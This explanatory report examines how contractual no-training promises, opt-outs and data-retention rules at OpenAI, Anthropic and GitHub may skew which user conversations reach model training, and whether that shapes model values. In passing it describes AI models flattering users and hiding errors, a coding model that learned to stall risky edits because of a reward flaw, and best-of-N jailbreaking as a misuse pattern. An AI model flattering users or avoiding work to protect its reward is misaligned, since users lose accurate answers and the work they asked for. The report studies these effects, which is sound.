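# How contractual training-data exclusions shape which values and behaviors models learn

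## Where user data enter a model's training

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its predictions fit a body of data. Some of that data comes from people who use the chatbots.

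How much users contribute to training depends partly on the terms that cover them. Developers serve individuals under consumer terms and organizations, including customers who connect their own software to a model through a programming interface (API), under business terms. In its March 2026 help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says it may train on individuals' content unless they opt out, and that it does not train on business or API content by default. A contractual exclusion is a term in an agreement that bars a developer from training on a customer's data. An opt-out is a choice that removes data the developer would otherwise use. The training pool is the data a developer may still train on after all exclusions.

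If that pool contains little office work and a lot of private conversation, models might learn habits that suit private conversation and apply them to office work. Whether they do depends on the role user data play in training, which varies by stage.

### Pretraining

Pretraining gives a model its command of language and most of its factual knowledge. The model predicts each next word in a text, and the developer adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are nearly random at first, but after training on a lot of text, it favors plausible endings such as "right", "around" or "back".

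Users can contribute plain text at this stage through forum posts and blogs that a developer collects from the web, and possibly through their conversations. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, including individual users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. OpenAI does not specify the stage at which it used those interactions. One customer's files would be a minute fraction of a body of text that large.

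Suppose an accountant pastes a ledger into a chatbot and asks it to check the entries. The model replies that everything is in order and compliments the bookkeeping. The accountant rejects the answer because the March rent appears twice. If the developer added this exchange to the pretraining text, the model would learn a little about how ledgers look and how accountants write. It would also learn to predict the faulty answer in the same way as the complaint, because plain next-word prediction doesn't rank one above the other.

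### Supervised fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, which makes those answers more likely. People or existing models write the answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

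Users can supply the requests, which show a developer what people ask for. They can also supply corrections, or whole conversations that the developer judges good enough to imitate. Pairing the accountant's request with an answer that points out the duplicate rent would mainly teach the model a skill. If the answer also points out the error first, instead of opening with a compliment, it teaches conduct as well.

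Fine-tuning can quickly shape a model's behavior, even when nobody intends it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same models on two public datasets and measured their stances on contested topics. WildChat contains real conversations between people and earlier OpenAI models, while Alpaca contains synthetic, task-oriented examples. Training on WildChat raised one small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change coming in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data, where 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

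Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote many of the dataset's answers and tended to give neutral, refusal-style replies. So "training on user data" can mean training on an older assistant's style, with users supplying only the questions. A developer could also discard the original reply to the accountant's request and pair the request with a new answer in any style.

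### Preference learning and reinforcement learning

In preference learning, a person or another model judges which of two answers to the same request is better, and training makes that answer more likely. A common formula puts the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r gives each answer a numerical score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A's score is 2 higher, it is about 88%. Some methods first fit r to the comparisons and then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. Others, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the model on the comparisons directly.

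Users can provide these judgments by rating answers or choosing between two of them. Paid workers can also provide them, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers who select preferred answers. For the ledger, a developer might pair the rejected reply with a corrected one. If only one reply finds the duplicate rent, the comparison teaches the model to check. If both find it but one buries it under praise, the judge's choice determines whether the comparison teaches candor or the reverse.

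In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says their relative weights shape the model's behavior. It blamed one flattering version of ChatGPT partly on a signal it had added based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

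A rating is only one of the traces users leave. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting service, lists the data it may collect from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant:

- suggestions they accept or modify
- prompts and the code around the cursor
- comments and file names
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

It leaves out Copilot's business and enterprise plans. The maker of the Cursor code editor turns similar traces into rewards for its Composer model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after this training, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

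In the same training, records of accepted edits also taught Composer an unwanted form of caution, even though such records look like evidence about skill. The reward depended partly on the edits the model made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate fell until the developers changed the reward.

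Even an ordinary complaint can serve as a training signal, without anyone having to label data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the probability the model gives each token of its own answer before and after it reads the user's next message. The signal for a token is the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. Suppose the model tells an accountant that everything is "in order", and the accountant replies that the rent appears twice. If the probability of the words "in order" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the model has read the reply, the signal is log(0.1/0.6), about −1.8, and training makes those words less likely next time.

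Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on users' follow-ups in 14,000 WildChat conversations. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general answer quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of instruction following. A smaller Qwen model gained more on the first test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These results show that a model can learn something from follow-ups. The tests measured usefulness, however, so the effect on candor remains an open question.

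### What counts as a value

A model's behavior is what it does in a given situation. Its values, in the operational sense, are stable tendencies in what it favors when aims conflict, without any claim about what it wants or feels. Softening bad news about one ledger is a behavior, but a model that does so across ledgers, contract drafts and code shows that it values approval over candor.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measures such tendencies using more than 300,000 generated requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to meet the board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers scored the answers of twelve models from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The models' answers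 differed substantially on over 70,000 requests, and for most values the differences followed the developer. Claude models favored ethical responsibility, for example, while OpenAI's models favored efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for "business effectiveness". Comparing finished models cannot trace these differences to user data, because the developers also differ in their written guidelines and much else.

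Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how language models trade candor against approval in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked models what a speaker would say about a friend's bad cake, then fitted a formula from research on human politeness. The formula separately weighs how well the words convey the speaker's true opinion, how good they make the listener feel, and the impression the speaker wants to give of balancing the two. In the ledger case, more weight on conveying the true opinion favors "the rent appears twice" over "nearly perfect". Instructions to be informative or kind shifted these weights more in models than in people, so a measurement of a model's tendency has to specify the instructions the model was given.

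Murthy and colleagues also trained open models on two sets of feedback and found that the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback. They suggest pretraining data as one reason. But their starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining and earlier fine-tuning.

### The argument and what would refute it

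The worry about professional work can now be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Contracts and opt-outs remove much professional data from the training pool.
2. The data they remove differ from the data that remain.
3. Data of this kind shape a model's conduct.
4. Nothing else replaces what is missing.

Therefore models carry consumer-shaped conduct into professional work.

Premise 1 is about how much professional work reaches developers. A professional setting is any use of a model for an occupation's or organization's tasks, whichever plan the user is on. If the accountant works from a personal account and has not opted out, the ledger may remain available for training. The premise would fail if developers received enough professional work this way or from businesses that opt in. Developers can also use data from their own staff. GitHub trained on Microsoft employees' interactions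 and reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages.

Large exclusions would do little harm if they were random. Premise 2 therefore depends on selection skew, a difference between the training pool and actual use that arises because some kinds of use are excluded more often than others. Finding the same tasks, stakes and reactions in the pool as in actual use would refute the premise. If ledger reviews are rare in the pool, a developer can give the remaining ones more weight, but reweighting cannot fill a support gap, where a kind of task is wholly absent.

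An experiment would refute premise 3, the causal one, if it changed the mix of user data, held everything else fixed and found no change in conduct. So far the controlled evidence supports the premise, at least for opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers in which one group's view made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the examples. The models became more lopsided than their data on the questions that training covered, and leaned the same way, though less, on other questions. A modest skew in user data might therefore produce a larger one in conduct. However, giving opinions in a survey is a different task from reviewing a ledger. Having the models reason before answering also reduced the exaggeration, though the lean remained.

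The effect also depends on the training stage and on how sharply the examples differ. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on two standard preference datasets after fine-tuning changed models' stances little, probably because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style. One exception was support for climate action, which rose by 0.27 under one method. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite stances, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 0.53. Google DeepMind researchers trained two Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and they scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families. If the result does hold more widely, user ratings may matter less than example answers.

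In a later post, Google DeepMind researchers report that filtering examples with an unwanted trait out of the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. This does not refute premise 3, since the remaining examples may carry the trait less visibly, but it does mean that the number of flattering conversations in the pool is a poor predictor of how much a model will flatter.

Premise 4 is probably the most open to challenge. It would be false if a model trained on substitutes for the missing customer data behaved in professional settings like one trained on the data itself. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of real-world knowledge work and generated synthetic data with its earlier models. Anthropic uses post-training to try to instill the values in a written constitution. But substitutes can pass on traits from their source. Liu and colleagues found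 that student models picked up a teacher model's preferences from training text that contained no explicit opinion questions.

The argument depends on excluded data staying out of training. If a developer trained on the accountant's ledger despite its promise, premise 1 would be false whatever the contract said. The accountant would have trouble finding out, because a trained model consists of weights and contains no list of documents to search. Evidence would have to come from the model's behavior or the developer's records.

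## What no-training promises cover

A business that buys access to a language model usually receives several promises about its data, only one of which concerns training. Premise 1 was that contracts and opt-outs remove much professional data from the training pool. How much they remove depends on which customers get the no-training promise and which data its exceptions allow into training.

### Four different promises

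Suppose the accountant works at a firm with a business plan and pastes the ledger there. The developer could promise the firm any of the following:

- no training: it will not use the ledger to adjust a model's weights
- no retention: it will not store the ledger after the model has answered
- no human review: its staff will not read the ledger
- no sharing: it will not pass the ledger to other companies

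A developer can make one of these promises without the others. It could store the ledger for a month and never train on it. It could also train on a conversation that no employee has read, because software can select and prepare the text. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced training on users' chats and included a promise not to sell their data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* allows the company to share individual users' Copilot data with Microsoft and its other affiliates for AI development, but not with outside model providers for their own training.

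A promise not to retain data comes closest to ruling out training, since a developer cannot later train on text it did not keep. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that flag possibly harmful content, and it may store the content itself to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI likewise keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that it can review and report them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

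Zero data retention also covers only part of business use. Anthropic approves it one organization at a time, for eligible APIs and for Claude Code, its coding product, on Enterprise plans. When a firm's staff use the ordinary Claude chat app, Anthropic keeps copies of their conversations, and the firm relies on Anthropic's promise not to train on them.

### The terms by plan

Developers tie no-training promises to the customer's plan, regardless of what the customer uses the model for. Anthropic publishes two versions of *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumer plans and one for commercial products, with opposite defaults. OpenAI and GitHub divide customers in much the same way.

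| Provider and plan | Default | Who can change it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT for individuals | May train | The user | Temporary Chats stay out; an opt-out covers only new conversations |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Healthcare, Edu and Teachers; API | No training | The organization, by opting in | API customers can share data by giving feedback |
| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | May train | The user | Incognito chats stay out; feedback and safety-flagged chats can come in despite an opt-out |
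| Anthropic: Claude for Work, Government and Education; API | No training | The organization, by opting in | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release a whole conversation |
| GitHub: Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | May train | The user | Work in enterprise-owned repositories stays out |
| GitHub: Copilot Business and Enterprise | No training | The organization's agreement with GitHub governs | None listed |

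Customers who buy a model through another company's cloud are still covered by commercial terms. Anthropic's, for example, apply to organizations that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. When GitHub shares data with Microsoft for training, the user's opt-out and any enterprise protections still apply.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes this clause from Anthropic's Commercial Terms: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, however, a business can turn on "Development Partner Mode", which lets Anthropic train on what the business submits. OpenAI's API customers can also opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, a web page for trying out models.

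"May train" permits a developer to use conversations but doesn't specify how many it uses or in what form. Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. Filters like these might remove more from a payroll query than from a recipe request, which would reduce the professional detail even in the conversations that remain.

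### How consumer data came into the pool

Anthropic used to treat consumer and business data alike. According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024), the company trained on neither by default, though it could use a conversation with permission, such as when someone clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

That changed in August 2025, when Anthropic announced new terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans that let it train on chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. Existing users saw a pop-up with the new terms and a training setting. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that they had until September 28 to decide, but Anthropic then moved the deadline to October 8. After October 8, they had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

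Anthropic presented the setting as a choice to allow training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Previously users had to enable training, and now they have to disable it. Terms.Law, a site that compares AI companies' terms, also interprets the setting as on unless the user turns it off. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Anthropic required users to answer but preselected "yes". That default is likely to opt in people who accept new terms without studying them, some of whom use a personal plan for work.

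Anthropic also keeps users' data for five years if they allow training, compared with 30 days if they decline. Five years is long enough to use one conversation for several generations of models, and Anthropic says it may reuse training material for newer versions. Chats from before the change stay out of training unless the user resumes them, and deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July 2026 revision left users in control of the training setting.

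Anthropic's August 2025 policy change applied to consumer accounts and left business terms unchanged. Until then, Anthropic could learn from Claude users on any plan mainly through feedback, flagged chats and volunteers. Claude models trained since then may draw on ordinary consumer conversations but not on ordinary business ones.

GitHub made a similar change on April 24, 2026, when it began training models on interactions from the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. It had previously relied on public code, hand-written samples and data from Microsoft employees. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect this data for product improvement did not have to opt out again. For anyone who opts out later, collection stops only from that point on.

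Whether GitHub may use an interaction depends on the user's plan and on who owns the repository, which stores a project's code and its history. GitHub excludes interactions from "enterprise-owned repositories", which protects a company whose developer uses a personal Copilot plan on the company's code. But GitHub's announcement does not define "enterprise-owned", so a small firm that keeps its code under an ordinary account cannot assume that the exclusion applies.

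In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require asking for consent first, though users can object. GitHub also says the list of products covered may grow as it adds AI features, but under the present terms this would not change the business exclusion.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

In June 2026 Anthropic began storing prompts and outputs for 30 days when customers used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even if those customers previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule to models whose abilities create elevated risk if misused. A business customer could easily take the storage requirement as a first step toward training on its data.

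The purpose of retaining conversations was to detect attacks that can't be seen in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it may miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when automated systems flag possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

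None of this gave Anthropic a right to train on the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the rule "was not motivated by a desire to train on enterprise data". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but its commercial terms also bar such training whether or not it stores the data. The company also expected to lose business over the rule. An Anthropic risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, called the decision essential to security but predicted that customers would dislike it.

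OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can decide whether to share the content. OpenAI was then testing the system with early customers and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The offer excluded consumer ChatGPT plans.

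Anthropic then announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Many were in regulated industries, where rules tightly limit who may see legal files, drug-safety reports or financial information. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

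The safeguards entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). They work on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft Foundry support is still to come (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The 30-day rule remains the default for a list of Anthropic's most capable models, which has included Fable 5.2 since November 9. Eligible customers can still get temporary zero retention for the Fable models, and the rule does not apply to Claude models outside the list.

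The two companies disagreed about who should hold the records and who could look at them. Both kept business content out of training by default, so Claude should learn no more from a bank under the 30-day rule than under zero retention. But the bank has to trust Anthropic more under the 30-day rule, because a developer can break its promise and train on the bank's prompts only if it has kept them.

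### Where the promises leak

The firm's contract covers only what passes through the firm's services, so a ledger that the accountant pastes into a personal account falls under consumer terms. If an employee plans a holiday on the firm's account, the contract also excludes that private conversation from training.

Employers can restrict the use of personal accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval. The rule doesn't bind GitHub, so if someone ignores it, only GitHub's exception for enterprise-owned repositories might keep the code out of the training pool.

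Even on a business account, rating a response can make a conversation available for training. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic separates the entire conversation from the user's and customer's IDs, stores it for up to five years, and may train on it. If the accountant clicks thumbs-down because Claude missed the duplicate rent, the stored conversation includes the pasted ledger. If Claude had instead read the ledger through a connector (a link to an outside service such as Google Drive), the raw file would be excluded, but any figures Claude repeated in its answer would still be included.

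Even when a firm's contract bars training, an employee can make an exception for a conversation by rating it. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this by turning off ratings for the whole organization. If they leave ratings on, the business conversations that reach Anthropic are the ones employees were pleased or annoyed enough to rate, so they are unlikely to be typical of the firm's work.

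The exception for chats flagged for safety is narrower, but its limits are less clear. Suppose a security consultant has opted out on a personal plan and asks Claude how an attacker might exploit a client's software. If Anthropic's systems flag the conversation for review, the company may still use it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the purpose is to detect violations and enforce the usage policy, which includes training models for the company's safety team. The consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, also allow training to "advance our safety research", which could cover more than models that detect violations.

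An earlier Anthropic privacy policy already allowed the exception before the 2025 change, when the company did not otherwise train on chats by default. The exception probably has little influence on how Claude treats a ledger, because a model that detects misuse is different from one that answers accountants. Business customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get a stricter promise that Anthropic will not train its models or classifiers on their monitoring data.

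Private code can enter training data while a developer is working on it. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning files in storage. But when a developer on a personal plan opens one of those files, Copilot reads the code around the cursor to suggest the next lines. GitHub may train on that code and the suggestion unless the developer has opted out or the repository is enterprise-owned. Over months of work, much of a private project could pass through Copilot. A freelancer may therefore share a client's code with GitHub without making the repository public.

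### Which professional data stay out

The exclusion is most complete for work that runs through an organization's own software. When a program sends invoices to an API overnight, no user is there to rate the responses, and the developer may not train on the invoices unless the program's owner opts in. Staff chats on business plans are nearly as well protected, except for chats that someone rates. Together, these uses include much of what banks, hospitals and law firms do with these models, as well as the products that other companies build on them.

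AI developers could still find plenty of professional work in individual accounts. Freelancers and sole traders often have no organization to buy a business plan for them, and employees may use personal accounts with or without permission. Professional use of individual accounts is especially likely in programming, because Claude Code and Copilot both come with individual plans. Premise 1 therefore holds for work done through organizations' accounts but not for professional work in general.

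Even when a professional conversation remains in the training pool, part of it may be missing. Anthropic excludes raw connector content for consumers who allow training as well as for businesses. If a freelance accountant asks Claude to check a ledger stored in Google Drive, Anthropic may have the question and the answer without the ledger. It could learn how the accountant reacted to the answer, but it would struggle to tell whether Claude had found every error. An answer that pleased the accountant could look like a good example even if Claude had missed a duplicate rent entry.

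## How the conversations left for training differ from business use

Premise 2 was that contracts and opt-outs remove data that differ from the data left for training. Testing this for conversations requires comparing use under business terms with use under consumer terms, then working out how opt-outs change what is left.

### Selection skew and support gaps

The size of the selection skew depends on how unevenly the exclusions fall. The share of each kind of use in the pool is proportional to its share of all use times its chance of being kept:

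share of pool = (share of use × chance of being kept) ÷ (sum of that product over all kinds of use)

Suppose a developer handles 1,000 conversations, half under business terms and half under consumer terms. Professional tasks account for 400 of the business conversations and 150 of the consumer ones. The developer excludes every business conversation from training, and some consumers opt out.

| Conversations | Professional | Other | Professional share |
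|---|---|---|---|
| All use | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| Under business terms | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Under consumer terms | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| Pool if a random fifth of consumer conversations opt out | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| Pool if 40% of professional and 10% of other consumer conversations opt out | 90 | 315 | 22% |

The business exclusion alone cuts the professional share from 55% to 30%. It leaves 120 of every 550 professional conversations (22%) and 280 of every 450 others (62%), so 120 of the remaining 400 are professional. Random opt-outs don't change the professional share, but if people doing professional work opt out more often than others, the share falls further, to about 22%.

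A developer can correct these shares by reweighting. In the pool that is 30% professional, it could count each professional conversation 1.83 times (0.55 ÷ 0.30) and each other conversation 0.64 times (0.45 ÷ 0.70). The 120 professional conversations would then count as 220 and the other 280 as 180, which restores the 55% share. The developer needs to know the true share to do this, but it can measure business use without training on it, as Anthropic does for its API.

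For reweighting to work, the professional conversations in the pool must also resemble the excluded ones. If the 120 in the pool come mostly from freelancers and the 400 excluded ones mostly from banks, the extra weight gives the model more examples of freelance bookkeeping without adding any of bank reconciliation.

Filling a support gap takes new data, because the existing data has no examples to reweight. Suppose 50 of the business conversations are overnight runs in which a program sends invoices to the model, and nobody does this from a consumer account. These runs make up 5% of all use, but none of them would be kept for training. Even if one run were kept in a pool of 400, the developer would have to count it about 20 times to restore the 5%, and the model might mostly learn the quirks of that run.

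### Claude.ai and the API

The closest public measurements come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and one million API records, all from November 13 to 20, 2025. The Claude.ai conversations came from the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max). Claude classified both samples, matching tasks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

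| November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 34% | 46% |
| Educational tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Arts, design and media tasks | 11% | 6% |
| Directive exchanges | 32% | 64% |
| Claude judged the task successful | 67% | 49% |
| Estimated time for a person working alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |

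Another chapter of the report puts computer and mathematical tasks at 36% of Claude.ai use and 52% of API use. The size of that gap is therefore uncertain, but these tasks clearly make up a larger share of API use.

Coding was the largest category on both services, which differed more in other categories. Educational tasks, mostly coursework help and teaching materials, were four times as common on Claude.ai as on the API. Office tasks, such as sorting emails under fixed labels or writing sales emails, were nearly twice as common on the API. On Claude.ai, 46% of conversations concerned work, 35% were personal and 19% were coursework.

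Automation also made up a larger share of API use (about three-quarters) than of Claude.ai use (45%). Anthropic counts an exchange as automation if the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, or if the user automates a task but gives feedback as needed. A model trained on the consumer side would be trained on many exchanges in which people react to its answers, like the accountant who complains about the duplicate rent, and on fewer in which a program sends in a ledger and files whatever comes back.

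Autonomy is how much the user leaves the model to decide, and a highly automated task can involve little of it, such as translating a paragraph into French. On average, Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy than API customers did, and their tasks would have taken a person longer. The API work was more businesslike than the consumer work, but it was not more demanding by these measures.

Some of the contrast may come from how Anthropic collects the records. An API record is a single request and answer, even when it comes from the middle of a longer exchange, but a Claude.ai record can be a whole conversation. This makes API tasks look shorter and may also lower their measured success rate, because Claude.ai users can correct a bad answer before Claude judges the result.

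The size of the selection skew depends on how much each service is used as well as on these shares. Anthropic drew equal samples from the two services, but their volumes may differ. If they were equally busy, work would make up 60% of their combined use, compared with 46% on the consumer side. If the API handled three times as much as the consumer service, the combined figure would be 67%. The skew would be 14 percentage points in the first case and 21 in the second, both less than the 25 points in the invented example.

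Neither sample includes Claude's Team and Enterprise chat plans. Employees probably use those plans for work, as businesses use the API, but in back-and-forth conversations like those on Claude.ai. If so, comparing Claude.ai with the API exaggerates how much business and consumer conversations differ in form.

### Changes during 2026

In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) repeated the measurements for February 5 to 12, 2026. The dataset, listed on Hugging Face with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), again labels the Claude.ai sample "Free, Pro, and Max". Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of the sample. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, leaving work at about 46%, as before.

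Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and part of the rise in personal use to an influx of casual users. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. As Claude attracts newcomers, the consumer conversations left for training may become more personal even if the terms don't change.

Automation fell sharply on the API, and Claude Code grew to a large share of the sampled traffic. This makes the API a less reliable stand-in for data excluded from training. Anthropic may train on some of the sampled traffic if it includes sessions from individual plans.

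Sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API work since November. Both seem like candidates for a support gap, though automated trading may not be wholly absent under consumer terms. When Anthropic began sampling use continuously in the spring of 2026, quantitative trading was among the Claude Code activities that rose most on weekends, and some of that is probably hobbyists' work.

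The spring figures also cover Cowork, a Claude product for longer tasks, so they are not directly comparable with February's. Personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. The share was lower in Claude Code and on the API. On weekends, people used Claude less for business correspondence and slide decks and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

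Documents and reports were the main output in 20% of work conversations but 6% of personal ones. Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%). A training pool with a larger share of personal conversations therefore contains more advice for individuals and fewer documents that colleagues or clients might rely on.

Reweighting by task would not correct for differences in how much of each task people delegate. On a five-point scale, users gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. For example, when Claude produced a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A developer could match the share of blog posts in the pool to actual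 use and still have too many conversations with long back-and-forth.

That comparison is between products rather than contracts, since Anthropic offers Claude Code under both sets of terms. Some of the difference between a model's behavior in chat and its behavior as an agent could therefore arise even if no business's data were excluded from training.

### ChatGPT on individual plans

OpenAI publishes a similar series for ChatGPT, *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026 from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro consumer plans. It leaves out enterprise messages and Codex, and OpenAI warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". OpenAI thus expects consumer chat to differ from overall use of its products in the direction that premise 2 predicts.

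However, the messages in Signals are not the same as OpenAI's training pool. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on individual users' Codex interactions, so the pool is probably more technical than the messages in Signals.

For the first version of the series, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month from adults and had a language model judge whether each was likely part of someone's work. The model's instructions included "rewrite this HR complaint" as a work example and "does ice reduce pimples?" as a non-work example. Many messages are harder to classify. A question about how to record a deposit could come from an accountant, a student or someone renting out a spare room.

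OpenAI (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use on consumer accounts followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people on individual plans were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. Outside work, they most often asked for information. If exclusions remove work messages, the remaining data will therefore contain a larger share of question answering and a smaller share of finished work, even if the topics stay the same.

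### Professional work under consumer terms

People do a lot of professional work on consumer plans, which is the main evidence against premise 2. Work was the largest category on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 46% of conversations, or about 460,000 in Anthropic's one-week sample. A developer with that many examples can teach a model a lot about work, even if work makes up a smaller share of the examples than of actual use.

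People with access to a business plan may still work from a personal account. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, studied more than 800,000 work-related messages from individual ChatGPT accounts. The senders were US users who also had ChatGPT Business accounts, and their jobs ranged from finance and law to design and engineering. Of the messages:

- 61.5% were generic tasks, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings
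- 21.8% were tasks from the sender's own occupation
- 16.8% were tasks from another occupation

Chin and Richmond selected work-related messages from the start, so their sample shows that people do a wide range of office work on individual accounts, but not how common such work is on those accounts. They also caution against applying the results to ChatGPT Enterprise users, who may work in larger organizations with stricter rules.

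Some finance work comes from people without finance training. In all seven non-finance occupations, calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks. The conversations left for training may therefore include many budgets and ledgers from salespeople and designers. A salesperson might thank the model for a ledger check that missed a duplicate rent entry, whereas an accountant would be more likely to object. If accountants are mostly on business plans, the conversations left for training still cover finance but lack some of the expert corrections.

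Some work use may also start on consumer plans and later move to business plans. According to OpenAI's *AI at Work*, employees often begin using ChatGPT at work before their employers introduce it. If they switch to a business plan once their employer buys one, the conversations left for training will include more first attempts at using a model for work than settled routines.

Programming is probably the best-represented kind of professional work. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and any of those sessions on individual plans could be available for training.

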